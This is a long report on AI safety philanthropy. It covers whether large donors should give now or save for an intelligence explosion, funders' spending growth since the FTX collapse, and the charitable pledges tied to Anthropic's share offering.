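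Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was much harsher in a passage that a reader posted below Manifund's reply. He argued that by the time of the explosion, either people will already have died or lost control, or they will be winning and funding will be abundant. In both cases, he wrote, "the points of highest leverage will be gone". He accepted that donors could hedge across futures, but thought they should spend their charitable money as quickly as possible.

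### What would make 5% the right figure

A simple calculation shows how much the two sides disagree. Suppose one fund supplies all the money for a cause. It gives a share x now, before the explosion, and the rest during the explosion, after that money has grown G-fold. The number p is the good a given sum is expected to do during the explosion, relative to the same sum now, taking into account the chance that money no longer helps.

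In the best plan, a dollar given now does as much good as a dollar kept for later:

x^(−η) = p · G · (G·(1 − x))^(−η).

Solving for the ratio of money kept to money given now yields

(1 − x)/x = (p · G^(1−η))^(1/η).

The table shows the best share to give before the explosion. The value of p is 1 in the middle two columns and 0.5 in the last column, which adds a 50% chance that later money is useless.

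| Speed of diminishing returns (η) | Money grows tenfold | Money grows a hundredfold | Tenfold, half the time useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 1% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 82% | 77% |

As in the formula for a single donor, high returns are a reason to wait only if η is below 1.

Cook's estimate for research spending corresponds to an η of 0.7. At that value, if money grows tenfold, giving 5% now is best only if a dollar is expected to do about four times as much good during the explosion as it does now. If money grows hundredfold, a dollar needs to do twice as much good. Manifund's 30–50% is best under tenfold growth if a dollar is expected to do between half and nine-tenths as much good later. The two sides' implied estimates of how useful money will be during the explosion therefore differ by a factor of four to eight. If η is 1, the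 draft's 5% is best only if later money is 19 times as useful.

The calculation uses the same η for both periods. If AI workers do remove the hiring bottleneck, returns would diminish more slowly later, and the best share to give now would be lower than in the table. The calculation also leaves out other funders.

### Does a dollar do more good if AGI comes soon?

How much donors should hold back depends partly on which AI arrival dates deserve the most attention. In a rough Forethought research note from January 2026, MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned the view that work aimed at short timelines does the most good. They considered scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They define leverage as the good someone can expect to do if a given scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is.

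The leverage of work to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The leverage of work to improve that future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. The usual argument for short timelines is based only on the reduction in risk.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying the probabilities of four steps going well, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in the chance of a near-best future, and that such a future requires all four steps to go well.

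| Step | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up with nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
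| People reflect well and bargain fairly | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and 54% more by MacAskill's. A donor who cares about takeover should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by that much more in that scenario. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, so the 2035 future is worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, not 93%.

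The 2027 scenario scores lower mainly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 scenario scores lower mainly because China is more likely to lead by then, and both researchers think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese leadership. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over everyone else at 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. Both researchers had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures. They warned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could put 2027 first. They also warned that some of the figures were guesses they couldn't fully explain.

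Donors may also be able to remove more risk if timelines are short, though there are arguments on both sides. There is more risk to reduce in that case, and governments and other donors have had less time to act. AI safety researchers also have close ties to the companies now in the lead, so those companies are more likely to adopt their ideas.

Longer timelines give donors time to build up money, researchers and knowledge. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times larger after eight more years. Longer timelines probably also mean slower progress once AI research is automated, which would leave more time to use AI workers while people can still control them.

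Taylor and MacAskill concluded that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on shorter timelines, because skilled people would be the scarce resource. They concluded that funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to use well in a year or two. For work on the quality of the future, they tentatively favoured scenarios closer to 2045.

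The differences in value alone would barely change a spending rate. For the funder who gives equal odds to average waits of 5 and 25 years, the simple rule recommends spending 6.7% a year. If the longer scenario counts for 29–54% more, the best rate falls to about 6%. A funder would have to believe the differences in leverage were much larger for them to matter as much as the forecast.

But the note is a problem for the July argument under the shortest timelines. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Taylor and MacAskill expect that progress will be rapid, that there will be little time to use AI workers that people can control, and that the safety community won't be able to spend most of its money usefully. Saving for the explosion looks much better if progress is slower, which they associate with later automation.

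### Buying AI shares in order to give more later

Donors who wait could hold shares in AI companies, which should pay best if AI advances quickly. They would then have the most money in the scenario where they may need it most. Some donors call this mission hedging.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. AI shares turn $1 billion into $3.5 billion if progress is fast and $0.5 billion if it is slow, while a general share fund reaches $2 billion in either case. Both average $2 billion. The AI shares do 38% more good than the general fund if a dollar does three times as much good under fast progress as under slow progress, and 38% less if it does a third as much. Diminishing returns would shift the comparison toward the general fund.

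The strategy therefore depends on leverage. In their January note, Taylor and MacAskill wrote that investing in today's leading AI companies is most valuable under short timelines, because on longer ones the industry may slump or other companies may overtake them. But they also thought money has less leverage on short timelines. If so, AI shares would pay best when money has the least leverage, which weakens the case for the strategy.

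The size of the expected gains is also in dispute. A commenter on the Manifund post objected that if such returns were easy to get, everyone who believed in them should start a rival to Jane Street, a large trading firm. Manifund pointed to the strong recent returns of companies such as Nvidia. The commenter held as many AI investments as they could, but said this was very different from treating the returns as known in advance. A donor who bets a whole endowment on AI investments could lose most of it.

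Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI speeds up the problem the donor hopes to solve. The size of this effect depends on which shares the donor buys. Buying newly issued shares gives the company cash it can spend on larger models, and a $1 billion purchase in a $20 billion funding round would supply 5% of the money. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no cash directly, but it slightly raises the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. In either case, other investors might have bought the shares anyway.

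Many of the donors in this dispute already own AI shares through their work, and Manifund noted that much of that wealth is still hard to sell. Holding these shares adds no new money to the company. But a funder whose future giving depends on an AI company's value may hesitate to support regulation that would lower it, and this conflict of interest lasts as long as the funder waits to give.

### What the disagreement depends on

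The deepest disagreement is probably over whether survival matters more than the quality of the future. Carol N (2026), who wrote Manifund's reply, made this point in the discussion below it, explaining that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so aiming for the best of them does far more good than preventing extinction. On that view, donors have more reason to wait until they know better how to influence the long-term future.

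The figures in the January note show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 90% in the 2035 scenario. With MacAskill's value of 0.068, removing all the remaining risk adds 0.0068. Raising the chance of a near-best future by one percentage point adds more, 0.009. With Taylor's value of 0.27, removing the risk adds 0.027, three times as much as the one-point improvement. Both results assume that only near-best futures count for much. A donor who thinks an ordinary good future has most of the possible value will side with Mowshowitz.

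This disagreement is mostly philosophical, so evidence can settle only part of it. Signs that an AI takeover is likely, such as safety methods failing as systems become more capable, should move even donors who care mainly about quality towards spending sooner. Caring about quality also doesn't necessarily mean waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems and should prepare for them now.

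Whether to wait also depends on when the danger comes. If people lose control early in the intelligence explosion, money saved for its later stages is worthless. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, guessed that most of the risk comes later, once AI is superhuman even at tasks whose results are hard to check, such as long-term strategy. He was very uncertain and recommended investing some effort in every approach. Serious attempts by today's systems to escape human control would suggest that the risk comes earlier than he thinks. If capable systems did much of the research for several years and stayed under control, that would support waiting.

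The length of the fastest period also matters. If it followed the draft, the $10 billion fund would enter 2030 with 95% of its money unspent, which would be $95 billion if that money had grown tenfold. Spending it within two years would mean giving more than 300 times as much each year as before. According to an essay on feedback loops in the same Forethought newsletter, each round of AI improving AI may take months or years, which suggests a longer window than a continuous mathematical model would. Donors can watch how much faster each new generation of models arrives, and whether building chips and running large experiments slows progress.

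Even a long window helps only if AI systems can do the work of grantmakers and charities. Funders can start testing this now. A funder could let AI systems assess a sample of applications, fund some of the ones they choose, and compare the results after two or three years with those of grants chosen by human staff. It could also fund a few projects that AI systems mostly run. If the systems made good choices but still had to wait years for results, MacAskill's worry about learning would be justified.

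Finally, the two sides disagree about how many of today's grants make later grants more effective. If most do, MacAskill's own preference for that kind of spending implies giving far more than 5%. A funder can get some evidence by checking whether the organisations it supported five years ago could now use ten times as much money, and whether new organisations with similar aims caught up quickly.

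Some preparation can't wait. A commenter on Manifund's reply gave two examples with long lead times, growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. The commenter thought both should be finished well before AGI, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will rise as it approaches. Cotton-Barratt's proposals for AI safety research are cheaper but also need an early start. He suggests building benchmarks and collecting training data now, so that AI systems can later help with theoretical AI safety work, where progress is hard to measure.

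## How have AI safety funders changed their spending since 2022?

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, committed about twice as much to AI safety in 2025 as in 2024, and it expects its 2026 commitments to be almost three times the 2025 figure. Its giving was already growing while MacAskill and Manifund argued over whether large donors should give 5% or 30–50% of their budgets before 2030. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff, so Coefficient Giving researches causes and recommends grants for it to make.

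This growth is recent. AI safety lost a major funder in 2022, and Open Philanthropy's total giving probably fell in 2024.

### The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

The FTX Future Fund gave money from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, to longtermist causes, which aim to protect people in the distant future, for example by preventing human extinction. It gave out about $132 million, including roughly $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's page *Coefficient Giving*.

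*Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, an online post, cites a Forbes figure showing that the FTX Foundation, which ran the Future Fund, had given a total of $160 million by September 2022. The post includes a guess that 50–80% of this, or $80–128 million, went to longtermist causes. Both accounts are secondhand, but they roughly agree.

The $32 million for AI safety was about 40% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021. Grantees lost more than this comparison implies, because many had planned around much larger sums. Forbes estimated Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion in mid-2022, and the post estimates that total money available to effective altruism peaked at nearly $50 billion.

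FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Charities that had relied on the FTX fund's promises were left short, and some grants it had already paid were subject to clawback, in which a bankrupt company's creditors recover earlier payments, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.)

Open Philanthropy opened an emergency application process for affected grantees in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism, according to Longterm Wiki. It judged applications on cost-effectiveness and did not promise to replace the lost grants. It also decided it had to raise its standard for longtermist grants, partly because the field was growing and its own spending was already rising. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* expresses doubt that Open Philanthropy's staff could assess enough grants to fill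 the gap.

### Total giving from 2021 to 2025

Open Philanthropy's annual reviews give totals for all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger) reports over $400 million in grants for 2021. Berger's later reviews report over $650 million for 2022 (*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*) and over $750 million for 2023 (*Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, 2024). The 2022 total probably includes $150 million for a one-time competition that funded other grantmakers, so ordinary grants probably grew more from 2022 to 2023 than the totals show.

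The reviews show that longtermist grants expanded in 2022, when the organisation used open calls to find hundreds of small projects and individuals. But Coefficient Giving's series for AI safety starts in 2024, and it does not appear to have released 2022 or 2023 figures using the same definition, so the series cannot show whether spending in 2024 was typical or low.

There are signs that Coefficient Giving's spending was low in 2024. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024. If the 2025 total was close to $1 billion, the 2024 total was at most about $670 million, less than in 2023. The letter also describes a slow start for the technical AI safety team in 2024.

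Coefficient Giving wrote in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that it had raised its standard for global health grants in 2023 partly because Good Ventures' assets had fallen. By December 2025, Good Ventures' available assets were roughly 50% higher than at the end of 2023, and it wanted to give faster.

### Two doublings, or one jump?

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives the figures for technical AI safety, security and field-building:

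| Year | Committed | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | Not available |
| 2025 | $351 million | 2.1 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (forecast) | About 2.9 |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the 2026 total is $1 billion, the other eleven months average $59 million each, about twice the 2025 monthly average of $29 million. Excluding August, the pace of spending therefore doubled in 2026, as it had in 2025, and August accounts for the rest of the 2026 increase.

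A few grants can produce such a month. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligned AI, which is nearly as much as all the 2024 commitments combined. Observer describes the grant as "up to" $160 million, so part of the money may depend on how the organisation develops.

The two increases also had different causes. The 2025 increase came largely from the technical AI safety team, whose giving rose from $46 million to $157 million across more than 200 grants. According to Berger's letter, more capable AI systems had made safety experiments easier, so the field was now short of money and people rather than promising research directions. The team published a detailed request for proposals and simplified its approvals. If the wider series includes all the team's grants, the rest of the series grew only from $122 million to $194 million.

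The size of the 2026 increase surprised even Coefficient Giving. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because grantmakers might spend their time creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By May, staff expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of them. The plan therefore changed within about two months, which looks more like a sudden jump than steady growth.

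Payments will rise more smoothly than commitments because large grants are spread over several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Epoch's grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave the group over the previous four years, so its yearly support has risen to at least 2.7 times the earlier level.

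Suppose Coefficient Giving commits exactly $1 billion in 2026 and pays every grant in three equal yearly instalments, starting in the year of the commitment. The table compares its payments if later commitments stay at $1 billion a year with its payments if they return to the 2025 level of $351 million.

| Year | Payments if commitments stay at $1 billion | Payments if commitments return to $351 million |
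|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $506 million | $506 million |
| 2027 | $784 million | $567 million |
| 2028 | $1 billion | $567 million |
| 2029 | $1 billion | $351 million |

Even if new commitments fell by almost two-thirds in 2027, payments would still rise that year. A grantee would not see the cut until 2029. Real payment schedules vary by grant, so these amounts only illustrate the delay.

The totals also depend on how AI safety spending is defined. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest from 2026, puts the 2025 total at $400 million by counting public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. This is about 14% more than the organisation's own figure. The bulletin may include grants that the official series leaves out, because one of the funds covers global catastrophic risks in general and Coefficient Giving's definition does not mention policy work. The bulletin describes the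 value of Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants as unknown.

### Why Coefficient Giving says it is giving more

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in the September post that their own timelines had shortened, citing rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, fast revenue growth at AI companies, and personal experience of using the systems. The writer was uncertain about these forecasts and thought most of the work would be worth doing even if AGI took much longer.

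Berger's views moved in the same direction. He spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and was at first sceptical that AI work mattered as much as his colleagues thought. In his March letter, he wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had half expected progress to slow each year, but it had not. He added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent trends is also how financial bubbles form.

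Tuna describes a similar change in a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She had been glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but did not share their urgency until she had watched the evidence accumulate for years. None of the three mentions a particular forecast or a formula for turning one into a budget, so their reasoning is hard to compare with the models.

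The other reason in the September post is that a wave of new donors may soon arrive, many with fortunes from AI companies. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the post argues that money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. Coefficient Giving wants the field to be large enough to use the new money well.

It is difficult to tell how much of the increase came from shorter timelines, because Coefficient Giving's global health giving, which depends far less on AI, grew even faster. In July 2026, it raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities to $1 billion, from the $175 million it had planned seven months earlier.

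Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) ranks the causes of the global health increase:

- The most important was that it expected much more future funding from Good Ventures and other donors. If others will pay for later years, a funder should bring its own giving forward, as in Trammell's model of patient and impatient donors.
- A secondary factor was AI progress. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so rich that people need less health aid, so money for health charities is more useful before then.
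- Good Ventures has also long preferred to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving now defers to that preference more.

This ranking covers global health, and the September post doesn't rank the reasons for the AI increase. Still, global health funding grew nearly sixfold with AI timelines as a secondary factor, so Coefficient Giving would probably have raised its AI budget considerably even if nobody had changed their forecast. The two increases aren't fully comparable, because GiveWell's charities deliver services such as vaccinations and can absorb large sums quickly, while AI safety organisations have to recruit specialists first.

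The two budgets may also develop differently after 2026. Coefficient Giving called the GiveWell allocation "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it described the wider increase similarly. It aims to keep increasing its AI safety and biosecurity giving as long as it finds good opportunities. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

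### What it changed in order to give more

A budget increase doesn't help if nobody has time to assess the grants. The May recruitment post argued that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but that very few advisers could find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

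Coefficient Giving therefore reduced the work that each dollar requires. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and investigations are shorter. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute for AI safety research. It also gives larger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Grants to Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman's institute total at least $308 million, or nearly a third of the AI total for the year if they all fall within the year.

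Coefficient Giving has moved towards creating new organisations because it sees gaps that no applicant has offered to fill. This takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing old grants, so the funder closed a request for proposals that it would have preferred to keep open. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people to found AI safety organisations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams.

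In 2025, Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. The organisation's other AI teams cover particular subjects and hedge across short and long timelines. This arrangement resembles the mixed portfolio that Ord recommended for a funder who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive. Berger's letter likewise describes a diversified approach that supports work likely to help in many futures.

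Some readers doubted that staff time was the limit on spending. One commenter on the May post, who sometimes assesses applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million. That fund hires temporary assessors who move millions of dollars within a month or two. He argued that if their method works, Coefficient Giving could copy it, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop using it.

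A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that an organisation may have unmet needs because it wants money from other donors to avoid depending on one, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because the funder's staff have not had time to reassess it since the last grant. The grantmaker added that the new staff would mostly design strategies and recruit founders, which takes longer than choosing among applications. These replies explain some of the unfilled gaps, but in the last one the grantmaker concedes that quickly assessing existing applicants could move more money.

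Grantees' budgets are also growing. METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The article covers accusations about METR's funding that Protos did not verify.

### How much of the fortune this uses

Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $5 billion and intend to spend nearly all of their wealth within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reported that Good Ventures was approaching a level of spending consistent with that goal. Tuna similarly told Stanford PACS in 2026 that the couple "approach a spend-down rate".

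Good Ventures' founders signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half their wealth, in 2010 while in their twenties, so they are now in their forties at most. Spending down a fund in equal annual payments over another 40 years, at a 7% return, would take about 7.5% of its starting capital each year. Good Ventures held about $10 billion in November 2025, according to Observer, so it would pay out about $750 million a year.

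Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. Good Ventures therefore supplied about $800 million, or 8% of its capital, which fits a lifetime spend-down. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. That may be too low, because the AI budget and the GiveWell allocation already total more than $2 billion, and biosecurity adds at least $150 million.

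If Good Ventures paid $2 billion from $10 billion, it would spend 20% of its capital. A fund that kept paying out that much each year would be empty in about six years at a 7% return. GiveWell probably can't spend its whole allocation in 2026, though, and the increase in health funding is meant to happen only once.

An estimate for AI alone depends mainly on how much capital the couple has. The $10 billion at Good Ventures is close to the $10.1 billion in its latest available tax return. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that the couple had also put Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes later put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, according to Protos. A November 2025 Fortune headline put the couple's fortune at $20 billion, while figures in the Transformer article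 imply about $10 billion for Moskovitz. These two estimates may differ because only one includes the foundation.

The table divides the 2026 AI budget by four possible amounts of capital. It uses $1 billion for commitments and $506 million for payments, from the three-instalment example.

| Capital counted | Amount | Commitments as a share | Payments as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures only | $10 billion | 10% | 5.1% |
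| Good Ventures and the largest estimate of the Anthropic stake | $17.7 billion | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fortune's figure for the whole fortune | $20 billion | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Fortune's figure, with the Anthropic stake at its largest estimate | $27 billion | 3.7% | 1.9% |

A reasonable estimate is that AI commitments in 2026 are 4–10% of the couple's capital, and payments 2–5%. Based on the $10 billion figure alone, commitments were 3.5% of capital in 2025. The true rates could fall outside these ranges because most of the wealth is in assets whose value changes quickly, and shares of private companies, such as Anthropic as of May 2026, are hard to sell.

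These rates divide AI grants by capital that also pays for other causes, while the models count only money intended for AI. About half of Coefficient Giving's 2026 total is for AI safety. If half of the couple's capital is also for AI, the AI commitments are 20% of that half at $5 billion or 10% at $10 billion. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI risk funders were spending at most 3%.

The couple's capital may also rise and fall with the AI industry. Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds much AI safety work, have large exposure to AI companies (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). He raised the point in October 2026 while asking how likely the leading AI companies were to lose 80% of their value within two years. Falling assets had already contributed to Open Philanthropy's tighter standard in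 2023.

### Other funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives 2025 grants and 2026 expectations for most of the other funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and it warns that some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The table combines these figures with those above. "Directed" means an adviser recommended the grants and its donors paid for them.

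| Funder | Year | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | $132 million, about $32 million for AI safety | Given out, with some later clawed back |
| Open Philanthropy, all causes | 2022 | Over $650 million | Recommended |
| Open Philanthropy, all causes | 2023 | Over $750 million | Annual giving, basis unstated |
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | 2025 | Over $1 billion | Directed |
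| Coefficient Giving, all causes | 2026 | About $2 billion | Forecast |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2024 | $168 million | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2025 | $351 million | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | 2026 | Over $1 billion | Forecast of commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | Over $60 million | Directed |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2026 | About $350 million | Estimate |
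| Macroscopic Ventures | 2025 | $30 million | Basis unstated |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2026 | $100 million | Planned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $35 million | Basis unstated |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $20–40 million | Planned |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI safety | 2025 | $0 | Basis unstated |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI safety | 2026 | About $250 million | Estimate |

Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and runs its own funds, more than doubled its giving in 2025, from under $30 million in 2024. The 2026 estimate is less certain. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the bulletin doubles that increase to cover the full year. The estimate would be too high if Longview made a few large grants early in the year.

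Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse and on cooperation between advanced AI systems, said in a job advertisement that it plans to give $100 million in 2026, though this may include its other causes. It and the Astralis Foundation, another AI safety funder, are jointly offering about $10 million for projects on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, according to Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Applications close on 23 October 2026, and the funders aim to decide within eight weeks.

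The bulletin gives clear 2025 and 2026 figures for nine funders, which together spent about $540 million in 2025 and expect to spend $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 74% to 56%, even though its giving more than doubles by these figures. The other eight funders' combined spending grows from $141 million to $780 million, and Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic account for nearly all of that growth. If Longview's estimate is twice the real figure, the eight funders' spending still grows more than fourfold.

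Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is an exception, with roughly the same budget planned for 2026 as in 2025. Demand for its money has changed much more than the supply. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has assessed applications for the fund three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he struggled to find worthy ones in 2021 but found plenty in 2024. By 2025, he writes, many good applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also among the donors to Lightcone Commons, a new $20 million programme that uses the fund's selection method but plans four rounds a year.

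Spending trends differ among smaller funders. The bulletin puts the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects grants of $5,000 to $200,000, at about $3 million, less than it paid out in the past. The fund is in a transitional period that may delay funding. Manifund expects to give $6 million in 2026, the same as in 2025.

Governments have also entered the field since 2022, mainly through AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and other countries. Berger told Smith that these institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He expects some of the people philanthropists now fund to work for regulators later.

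## Does the money expected from AI fortunes make giving now worth more?

A dollar given to AI safety now does more good than a dollar invested for later if the field's budget will grow faster than the investment. The fortunes that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to charity could make the budget grow that fast. But the pledges are worth much more than the shares donors can sell soon, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

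### What donors have pledged

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. The promise is voluntary and the founders can revoke it. They have not set dates or named recipients, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*.

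The pledge's value changes with the share price. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, and 80% of them were worth about $150 billion at the first day's opening price of $111.50. Eight days later, onvista's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a low of about $73, which reduces the pledge's value to $99 billion.

Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million, to its Public Benefit Fund. The stake can grow by two percentage points if the share price passes about $124.50, and again at later thresholds, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch analysis.

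Employees can pledge shares too, and the company matches their pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that the employees' own pledges are worth about $23 billion at $95 a share. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the company says roughly half its staff take part.

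| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $73 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $99 billion | Founders can revoke it |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | $62 billion | Anthropic chooses when to give |
| Company match | 550 million | $46 billion | $40 billion | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | $20 billion | $18 billion | Employees may not follow through |
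| Total | 3.0 billion | $249 billion | $219 billion | |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is of similar size. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, put it at about $220 billion in May, up from $130 billion in late 2025.

### When they can sell

Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

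The largest release of shares comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so it will happen by mid-May 2027. Up to 3 billion shares could become available then, including shares that belong to investors. The co-founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so most of the largest pledge can't be turned into cash before November 2027.

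The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, suggested it might sell shares or eventually use dividends, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

Money can also take years to reach charities if employees put their shares in donor-advised funds. These funds pay out about a quarter of their assets each year on average (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, about a third of a gift would still be in the account after four years, assuming no investment growth. Adam Nash expects employees of AI companies to give more quickly, but he runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic.

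AI safety charities are therefore unlikely to receive large sums from employees before the second half of 2027, or from the founders before 2028.

### From pledges to yearly giving

Ransohoff estimates that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. She calculated this herself rather than adding up donors' plans, and she assumed that donors give away about 10% of their philanthropic capital each year. Together, these figures imply capital of about $370 billion.

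A participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that wealthy people gave only about 1–1.5% a year in earlier waves of new wealth. At those rates, $370 billion would lead to $3.7–5.6 billion in donations a year. This estimate may be too low, because the historical rates seem to cover all of a donor's wealth, while Ransohoff's figure includes only the part meant for charity.

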